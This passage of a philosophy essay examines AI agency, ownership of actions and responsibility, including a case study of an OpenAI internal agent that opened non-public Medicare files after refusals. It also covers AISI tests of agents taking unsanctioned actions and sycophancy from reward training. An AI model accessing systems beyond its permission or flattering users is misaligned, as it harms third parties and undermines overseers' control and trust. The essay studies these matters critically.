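### Requiring the right kind of history

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that the process leading to a person's behaviour must be both responsive to reasons and her own. She makes it her own by coming to see herself, on suitable evidence, as the source of what it leads her to do and as a fair target of praise and blame. Most people come to see themselves this way while growing up.

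Fischer concludes from this that Plum is not responsible when the scientists use the button, because they impose a way of reasoning that is not his. But a way of reasoning that Plum has had from the start can be his own even though others designed it, so Fischer holds that the programmed Plum is responsible, and so is Ernie. Pereboom answers that it cannot matter whether the programming took place a few seconds or forty years before the murder. However, Fischer's distinction is that the button replaces a way of reasoning that was already Plum's, while the programming replaces nothing, and this is true however many years pass.

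Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias offer a test that also excuses the programmed Plum and Ernie. They propose that an agent is the "causal source" of an action if nothing beyond her control has a stronger and more stable causal relation to it than her own reasoning does. Diana's plan has a stronger and more stable causal relation to Ernie's action than his reasoning does. Hannah Tierney and David Glick object that a pothole might be the causal source of a crash even though the driver was culpably distracted and is still to blame. *Artificial Moral Agency* answers that only another agent's action can deprive someone of ownership of an action.

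That revision deals with the pothole, but it implies that Plum would be responsible if a machine formed by chance had programmed him and not responsible if neuroscientists had, although he would be exactly the same man in both cases. Someone who shares Pereboom's doubts about Plum's responsibility would probably still have them if the machine had programmed him.

### Control that passes through another agent

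Buckareff thinks the button case lacks something more basic than freedom. He starts from a 1979 example by Christopher Peacocke. A neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to produce the nerve impulses that will carry them out. The man's body does what he intended, and his intention is among the causes. But what his body does is up to the neurophysiologist, so many philosophers deny that the man acts. This is a case of causal deviance, like the climber's, but the causal chain runs through a second agent's decision instead of through nervousness.

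According to Buckareff, the button case has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind about White and starts the process, but the neuroscientists guide it to the outcome they intend. He therefore does not intentionally decide to kill her, which explains why he is not responsible. In the ordinary case no second agent guides the process, so Plum does decide, even if determinism is true.

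Pereboom had anticipated part of this. He remarks that news of the home team's loss can make someone reason more selfishly, and that nobody thinks the person has stopped being an agent. Buckareff replies that nobody uses such news to guarantee a particular decision.

But a guarantee can work in more than one way. Peacocke's neurophysiologist takes over the step from intention to movement, whereas Pereboom's neuroscientists press a button once and Plum's own deliberation then produces the decision. If Plum would reconsider on seeing a police car pull up, as someone who responds to reasons might, he still seems to be making the decision, though under an influence that may excuse him. Buckareff's description would fit much better if the neuroscientists were watching, ready to press the button again if he reconsidered.

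Buckareff also applies his argument only to direct manipulation. He leaves aside the upbringing, Ernie and the program, which is the case that most resembles an AI system. He allows that Pereboom could start the argument from the program instead, but thinks it would then lose much of its appeal.

### Trained AI systems

AI developers shape a system's dispositions for a purpose. They can also manipulate a finished system directly, and Lindsey's injection of "bread" into a network's activity is a mild example. Buckareff does not discuss trained AI systems, so applying his view to them is an inference. If the developer of the woman's AI agent injected a pattern during her task to make it book a clinic that pays commission, the choice of clinic would be the developer's, not the system's. Buckareff thinks that an automatic device can implement its designer's intentions by proxy, so the same would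 hold if a separate program rewrote the booking request. He makes an exception for a prosthesis that only helps someone carry out their own decisions, and the ordinary booking tool is more like that.

If the developer had instead trained the system to prefer the clinic, the case would be like Plum's program. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* similarly distinguishes an android that someone operates from one that a programmer sets up and then leaves alone. The paper finds no reason to treat the second android as a mere object if it behaves just like a person.

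In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot's history would be a reason to deny that its actions are its own. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They then apply Mele's view that a value is not authentically a person's own if she cannot shed it and did not arrange to be in that position. They put robots in the position of an agent Mele imagined, whom a devil creates with such values already in place. Learning would not make a robot's values its own, they argue, because a robot needs an objective before it can learn, such as a reward to maximise, and other people supply that objective. They defended the same view in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

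Their description of learning fits some robots better than it fits language models. During post-training, a program separate from the model scores its replies, and that program does not run when the model later books an appointment. Training changes the model's dispositions, but these need not include a desire for high scores. So we cannot infer a system's aims just from what its developers rewarded.

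The larger difficulty is that people also have values they cannot shed. Nobody chooses to dislike pain or to want company. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that it matters how values are determined, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. But they also say that a compelled value need not come from an agent, so evolution seems to compel people as engineers compel robots. To exclude robots but not people, they need a difference that does not depend on who or what shaped the agent.

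| | Can the makers foresee particular actions? | Does the process replace earlier aims? | Can the agent revise its aims afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a program by hand | Often | No | Only as the program allows |
| Reward-based training | Mostly just tendencies | Not at first, but later training may | To some extent within a task; lasting change usually needs retraining |
| Human upbringing | Mostly just tendencies | Usually not | Often, over years |
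| Diana's creation of Ernie | Yes | No | Yes, though Diana foresees the result |
| The brainwashing of Beth | To a large extent | Yes | Yes, but her new values guide the revision |

The entries for AI systems and upbringing are generalisations, not findings from these papers.

*Foresight* seems to matter least for ownership. If Diana had made Ernie's zygote at random and only afterwards calculated what he would do, he would have lived the same life, and it is hard to see how her calculation could make his actions any less his own. Her foresight has more to do with what she is to blame for. AI developers have far less foresight than she does. For example, rewarding replies that people like can produce a system that flatters its users, which the developers may have strongly wanted to avoid.

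Diana has control as well as foresight, because she would have made a different zygote if this one had not suited her. On Deery and Nahmias's test, that control makes her the source. Their test gives a divided result for the woman's dental appointment, which is not their example. The developers' training explains why the system carries out requests, but not why it booked Friday rather than Thursday, which depended on the calendar and how the system processed it. So the system might be the source of booking Friday rather than Thursday without being the source of its helpfulness.

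In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that AI systems can identify and pursue goals. But she holds that they depend on the human goals and values in their design, and concludes that they cannot be morally responsible. *Artificial Moral Agency* is less strict, since it allows that designers could make an autonomous agent if their design were not the causal source of its actions. Designers might achieve this by leaving some of the agent's values to chance, but it would be strange if that made its actions its own.

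*The power to revise one's aims* separates people from current systems more clearly. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy after some years of killing and eventually becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could have such a history. A language model with fixed parameters may change its approach during a conversation, but the change rarely lasts beyond it. This results from how companies now run these systems, and lasting memory or further learning could change it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

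Strawson would say that such an agent could revise its aims only by using aims it already had. That is also true of the mercenary, whose unease must have come from something in him that his father had not destroyed. But the mercenary could let his own experience count against what others had taught him, which a system with fixed parameters largely cannot do. If ownership comes in degrees, this capacity seems the best candidate for what increases it.

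Developers can also undo a system's revisions by retraining it if its aims drift from what they want, whereas parents gradually lose their power to correct a child. A system supervised this way resembles the Plum whose neuroscientists would press the button a second time more closely than a grown child does.

On Fischer's view, it matters whether an agent already had aims before others changed it, so the order of training matters too. A network that has only learned to predict text has few aims, if any, so post-training mostly creates aims where there were none. On Fischer's reasoning about Plum, the assistant's dispositions could be its own if it could also come to see itself as responsible for them. Retraining a finished assistant to have different aims would be more like what the dean did to Beth. Fischer does not discuss this case, and the result is uncomfortable, because a system built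 from the start to serve its developers would have a better claim to its actions than one they had retrained to be independent.

Frankfurt and Bratman would set this history aside and ask what the system endorses now. A model that flatters a user after calling flattery wrong looks a little like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But Blandfort and Pawar found that models describe their own tendencies badly, so the remark may only repeat what assistants usually say about flattery. Better evidence would be a standing policy, in Bratman's sense, that kept the system from flattering users across many tasks, including those where users rewarded flattery.

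## What responsibility requires and who bears it for AI systems

When an AI agent harms someone, people will ask who is responsible, and they may mean several different things by it. Suppose that a pharmacist hands a customer the wrong tablets and he falls ill. She did not check the label because she thinks that customers like him are not worth the trouble. Philosophers distinguish four claims about her:

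- *Causal responsibility*: her handing over the tablets made him ill. This would be true even if the manufacturer had mislabelled the box.
- *Attributability*: the mistake reflects what she is like, here her contempt for certain customers. It would not if she had fainted and knocked the wrong box into his bag.
- *Answerability*: the customer can ask her why she didn't check, and expect her either to give reasons or to admit that she had no good ones.
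- *Accountability*: it is fair to blame her or to impose a sanction, such as ending her right to practise. If her employer had kept her at work for twenty hours, it might not be fair, however contemptuous she was.

Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability in 1996, and David Shoemaker later argued that answerability is a third kind of responsibility. Angela Smith thinks attributability and answerability are the same, because an attitude reflects a person if and only if others can ask her to justify it. Shoemaker replies that people sometimes act from attachments they cannot justify. A father who stays loyal to a son who has done terrible things may have no reasons to offer, though his loyalty reflects him deeply.

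Causal responsibility does not require an irreducible agent, since a storm can be causally responsible for a flood. Attributability and answerability don't seem to require one either. A supporter of the reductive view can say that the pharmacist's mistake reflects her because her contempt, which is a state of hers, led to it in the right way. Steward or Nida-Rümelin might object that if the reductive view were true, the pharmacist would not be doing anything, so there would be no action to reflect her. But that is an objection to the reductive view of action and doesn't add a requirement for responsibility. Accountability is more likely to require something extra, because blame and punishment hurt people.

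### Reasons, freedom and desert

According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person can be accountable without being an irreducible agent, and even if determinism is true. To find out whether the process behind her action responds to reasons, as they require, one imagines that process operating when there are good reasons to do something else. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions:

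- *Receptivity*: she would recognise such reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that makes sense. If she would see a fine of £100 as reason enough to check the label, she would see a fine of £200 that way too.
- *Reactivity*: in at least one of these situations, she would do the other thing for that reason.

The second condition is much weaker because people who know what they ought to do but don't do it are still to blame. Mele thinks it is too weak. He imagines a man so afraid of going outdoors that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he would leave if his house caught fire. The man meets the condition, yet it seems harsh to blame him. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that the fire would set off a different process from the one that kept him at home, but they would then need a way to tell processes apart that does not depend on whom we want to blame.

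This test is easier to apply to an AI agent than to a person, because a researcher can run the same network again with one reason changed. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The other runs are evidence of responsiveness to reasons only if the agents held back because they lacked permission, rather than because the tasks gave them no occasion to go further. An agent that passed a better test would still have to make the process its own, which for Fischer and Ravizza includes seeing itself as a fair target of blame.

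Libertarians require more for accountability. O'Connor and other agent-causal libertarians think a person is accountable only if she herself caused her decision, in a way that does not reduce to events causing it. Event-causal libertarians such as Kane do not require an irreducible agent, only that the person's reasons caused the decision without determining it.

O'Connor holds that the power to cause one's decisions emerges from the organisation of a physical system, so he has no obvious reason to deny that engineers could build something with this power. But nobody has a test for it, even in people, so we can't use his theory to tell whether a particular machine has it. Kane's requirement might be too easy for a machine to meet. Suppose an AI agent has two evenly balanced goals and radioactive decay settles which one it pursues. Few libertarians would want to call the agent accountable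 for the result, so they would have to explain what a person torn between two goals has that this system lacks.

Pereboom thinks agent causation would give people enough control to deserve blame in the basic sense, but that people probably aren't agent causes. Suppose that, given the physical laws and the state of the brain, the movements involved in a certain kind of choice have a probability of 0.32. If agents freely cause such choices, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to choose that way about 32 per cent of the time over thousands of cases. If they chose that way at some other rate, their choices would depart from the physical probabilities, and there is no evidence that human choices do. A defender of agent causation can reply that the 0.32 partly measures how strongly the agent's reasons incline her, so there is no coincidence. But this reply works only if the reasons have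 already fixed the odds, which leaves little for the agent to contribute.

Pereboom concludes that no one deserves blame in the basic sense. He keeps the practice of asking wrongdoers why they acted as they did, and he keeps a forward-looking kind of blame, in which people protest against what someone did in order to protect others, repair a relationship or help the wrongdoer improve. He compares detaining a dangerous criminal to quarantining someone with an infectious disease, who need not deserve to lose her freedom.

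On Pereboom's view, neither an AI agent nor the engineers who built it deserve to suffer, in the basic sense of desert, but different practices are useful for each. Retraining can improve an AI system and withdrawing it can protect people, but an apology from a system that produces apologies on request repairs very little. The usual worry about this view is that, without desert, it might be right to punish an innocent engineer if this made other engineers more careful. Pereboom answers that people have a right not to be used merely as a means. This right protects the engineer, but it is less clear what it implies for a company.

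### What a system would need

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent without being responsible. By their definition, something is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can be morally good or bad. They mention search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives although the search is only a game to them. As List notes, Floridi and Sanders think free will requires human-like internal states, but they don't think moral agency does.

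They call such agents accountable, but in a different sense from the pharmacist's case. Their sanctions are modifying a harmful program, disconnecting it or deleting it, and nobody needs to think these are fair to the program. Accountability in this sense is only causal responsibility together with a decision to correct the cause. It is useful when a system does harm, but it would apply equally to a faulty lift.

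List's standard is higher because he holds that responsibility requires free will, as defined by his three conditions. Courts look for this ordinary kind of free will when they distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, without asking whether the defendant could have broken the laws of nature or had formed her own character. Free will is not sufficient, however. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit also required that the agent face a morally significant choice and be able to judge its options in moral terms. A cat might have free will by List's three conditions but cannot make such judgments.

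Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Fernando Rudy-Hiller (2021) examined the usual philosophical conditions for responsibility and found that those concerning control and knowledge do not exclude machines in principle. The obstacle they identified is that a responsible agent must be aware of its actions *as its own*. John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the one making the mess. Until then, he knew that a shopper was spilling sugar but had no reason to check his own trolley. An AI agent might similarly have a record that "the agent in session 12 opened the files" without representing that agent as itself. Whether this kind of first-person representation requires consciousness is disputed, so Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave open whether a machine could be responsible. The prefill experiments showed a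 limited and unreliable ability of roughly this sort but gave no evidence that it involves consciousness.

Carissa Véliz (2021) thinks that only sentient beings, those that can feel, can be moral agents. She imagines "moral zombies", which behave like moral people but feel nothing. In her view, a being must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. She holds that a being that feels nothing cannot act for moral reasons, because its values are only items on a list with numbers beside them.

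If Véliz is right, responding to reasons in the pattern Fischer and Ravizza require is not enough to show that an agent recognises moral reasons, because a moral zombie would respond in the same way. One objection to her view is that people born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that hitting someone is wrong. Véliz can answer that they know grief, fear and other kinds of suffering. But then understanding a harm does not require having felt that particular harm, and it is unclear how much feeling is needed. Her argument is most persuasive about caring, because it is hard to see how anything could matter to a being that had never felt anything.

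Companies pose a problem for Véliz's view, because people hold them responsible although a company feels nothing beyond what its members feel. She could say that blaming a company is a way of blaming the people in it, who do feel. List and Pettit disagree, because they think an organisation can itself meet their conditions for responsibility. In 2021 List extended the comparison to AI systems. If a company can be responsible without being conscious, a lack of consciousness cannot disqualify a machine.

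Others think that only people and organisations can be responsible. Keshet bases this view on his claim that language models make no commitments. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, give the more practical reason that accountability works only if penalties affect behaviour, and penalties affect people because they dislike prison and want promotion. Low scores change a network during training, but the prospect of a penalty deters a finished system only if something in it gives weight to that prospect. A fine can influence a company because the people who run it care about its money. This explains why sanctions belong with people and organisations at present, but it does not rule out a future machine that penalties could influence.

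### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to be fairly answerable:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns from experience follows rules that nobody wrote, and its makers and users cannot fully predict what it will do.
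3. So nobody has enough control over some of what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either, so nobody is.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought that if such a weapon attacked surrendering soldiers, it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander, and pointless to punish a machine that cannot suffer.

The first step seems too strong. A man who lets a half-trained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but he is to blame because he knew that it might bite someone. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue along these lines that there is no responsibility gap. Either someone took an unreasonable risk and is to blame, or everyone took proper care and the harm was an accident for which nobody should be blamed. This is a good reply to Matthias, who treats not knowing exactly what will happen as if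 it were not knowing that something might. But it is little comfort if such accidents become common. John Danaher points out that people will still want somebody to punish, and may choose someone who does not deserve it.

Sven Nyholm replies that a machine usually acts under the authority of people who set its goals, watch it and can stop or change it, so responsibility lies with them. This suits a self-driving car monitored by engineers, but it suits an AI agent less well because, as the lawyer Everett Lupton told Live Science, nobody can follow every action of an advanced agent that makes many decisions quickly. He recommends limits on access, detailed logs, human approval for sensitive steps and automatic stops. A company that could have used these controls and did not can be held responsible for that omission.

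Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. A general might do this as a condition of using autonomous weapons. This ensures that somebody will answer questions and face sanctions, but agreeing to take the blame for an event does not make the event reflect one's character. Daniel Tigard makes a related point. He denies that there is a responsibility gap because, when a system causes harm, somebody can still bear other kinds of responsibility even if nobody bears one kind.

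Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI creates such gaps. They argue that "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost between a machine and an institution, result from decisions about how to design both. A government office can keep a clear line of human accountability and make sure its staff can check what its AI systems do. If it does not, the people who designed the arrangement have been negligent. This seems right about most offices, where somebody chose what the system may decide, but it does not follow that someone could have prevented every harm.

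Even if AI systems don't act, it doesn't follow that the people behind them are responsible. Keshet says that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions, but that claim doesn't identify which of them is answerable to an injured person. A falling roof tile doesn't act either. If it injures a passer-by, the manufacturer, the roofer or the landlord might be answerable, or nobody might be if a severe enough storm brought it down.

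Suppose the woman's AI agent cancels another patient's surgery to make room for her dental appointment. One company trained the model, another wrote the booking tool, a clinic connected the tool to its calendar and the woman made the request. Deciding who should answer for the cancellation requires finding out who knew it could happen, who could have prevented it and whose job it was to do so. These questions remain even if the cancellation was the AI agent's own action, since employers often have to answer for what their employees do. Institutions can also assign responsibility in advance. In the model of bureaucracy that Schmitz and Bryson discuss, civil servants carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules, and in return they accept close limits on their discretion.

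### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website belonging to Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. OpenAI says the information included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

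OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, while reviewing earlier tests and training. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He said it had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff wrote to technical contacts because they had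 thought of the incident as a technical matter. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI both developed and operated the agent, but the two roles raise different questions, because in most cases different companies fill them.

| | The AI system | OpenAI as developer | OpenAI as operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Yes | Yes, it trained the model | Yes, it set the task and ran the agent |
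| Attributability | At most a tendency to continue when refused access | What it rewarded in training, if that produced the tendency | Running the agent without the usual safeguards; the late notice |
| Answerability | It could produce reasons, but they would be poor evidence | Yes | Yes, and Kwon answered for it |
| Accountability | No fair blame on most views; people can correct or withdraw it | Depends on what it should have foreseen | Depends on the same for June; much clearer for the delay |

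OpenAI's statements treat the agent both as something that acts and as a tool. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes a spokesperson saying "our models took actions we did not intend", while Kwon told the committee that AI agents can be "used in an accidental way". The company is answerable under either description, because it chose to run the agent and decided how much access to give it.

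Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". A simple program that tries every possible route to a file would also keep trying after being refused, so persistence alone does not show disregard for permission. Attributing disregard to the system would require evidence that it represented the access as forbidden, went ahead anyway, and would do the same in other tasks. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving misaligned agents. This suggests a recurring tendency rather than a single accident, though the incidents may involve different models.

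Models predict their own behaviour badly, so if asked why it did not stop, the model would give an answer that reflected how AI assistants usually explain themselves more than what happened in this case. Loris Degioanni, who founded the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that oversight has to rely on independent records, not on what an agent reports about itself. Whoever answers for the intrusion also needs those records, so for now people have to answer for it.

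Whether it is fair to blame OpenAI for the intrusion depends on what it should have expected in June. The company's better-known attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came a month later, and Kwon described the situation as novel. But companies add safeguards to their models because they expect some of them to misbehave otherwise. OpenAI did not need to predict which website its agent would enter to know that an agent with fewer safeguards and internet access needed watching. By Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's reasoning, OpenAI's blame depends on whether it took reasonable care. The Australian government has not published its review of the incident, so outsiders cannot yet judge this with confidence.

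The delay in telling Australia is simpler. People at OpenAI knew what had happened by 12 August, and they waited four weeks. Matthias's argument does not apply to that decision, because nothing about how networks learn made it hard to predict or control. Kwon gave the company's reasons and accepted that they were not good enough, as answerability requires, but that did not identify who had decided to wait. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which an organisation does wrong although no one member's part seems serious enough to explain the result.

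The agency's own part was small by comparison. The portal was an old system, and Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. The portal's weak security may help to explain what happened, but it does not mean the agency was to blame.

Someone who agrees with Pereboom would care most about what changed afterwards. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for improper contact with the internet, and that this had let it tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. If so, the demand for answers did some good, whether or not anyone deserved to suffer.

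### Who is liable

No legal system treats an AI system as a person who can commit a crime or pay damages, so prosecutors have to look for intention or knowledge in people and companies. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) explains why this is difficult under the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which refers to acts done "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, doubts that prosecutors could attribute an AI agent's intention to the company, since there is no sign that any company told its agents to enter another network. FBI director Kash Patel has suggested that the bureau will concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes.

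Under Australia's Criminal Code, causing unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if the person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. A court can attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that OpenAI itself had the required intention and knowledge, not just that the agent pursued a goal.

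HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says that the agent broke no current law, but no court has ruled on this. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because the agent broke no current law.

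Civil law depends less on intention, and it can deal with harm caused by an AI system without deciding whether the system acts. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a man whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. A California law that took effect in 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

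Some rules impose liability without fault. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer, told the Associated Press that an AI company might resemble a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. In England and most American states, a tiger's keeper is liable even if he locked the cage. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive takes a comparable approach to defective products, which now include software. For products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, an injured person has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not carelessness. The directive would not have helped in a case like Medicare's, where the company had not released the model. Claims for damages would also achieve little there, since the government itself called the effects minor.

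Australia is considering a criminal offence that does not depend on intention. On 10 November, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one of them suggests making it a crime for a model's developer not to take reasonable precautions against the model's "harmful conduct". So far, this offence is only an option for departments to examine. The government also plans a regulator with powers to penalise companies, and a duty to report incidents quickly, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the legislation is expected in 2027.

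Australia already has an offence of this form for companies that fail to prevent the bribery of foreign officials, but in those cases some person has committed the crime of bribery. The proposed offence would refer to a model's "conduct" without requiring proof that the model intended it, so a court could convict a company without deciding whether the model had done anything. It would in effect adopt the reply to Matthias that blames people for the risks they take. As worded, though, it covers only the company that developed the model. If another firm removed the safeguards and ran the agent carelessly, the offence would not cover that firm, even though the developer might have taken every reasonable step.
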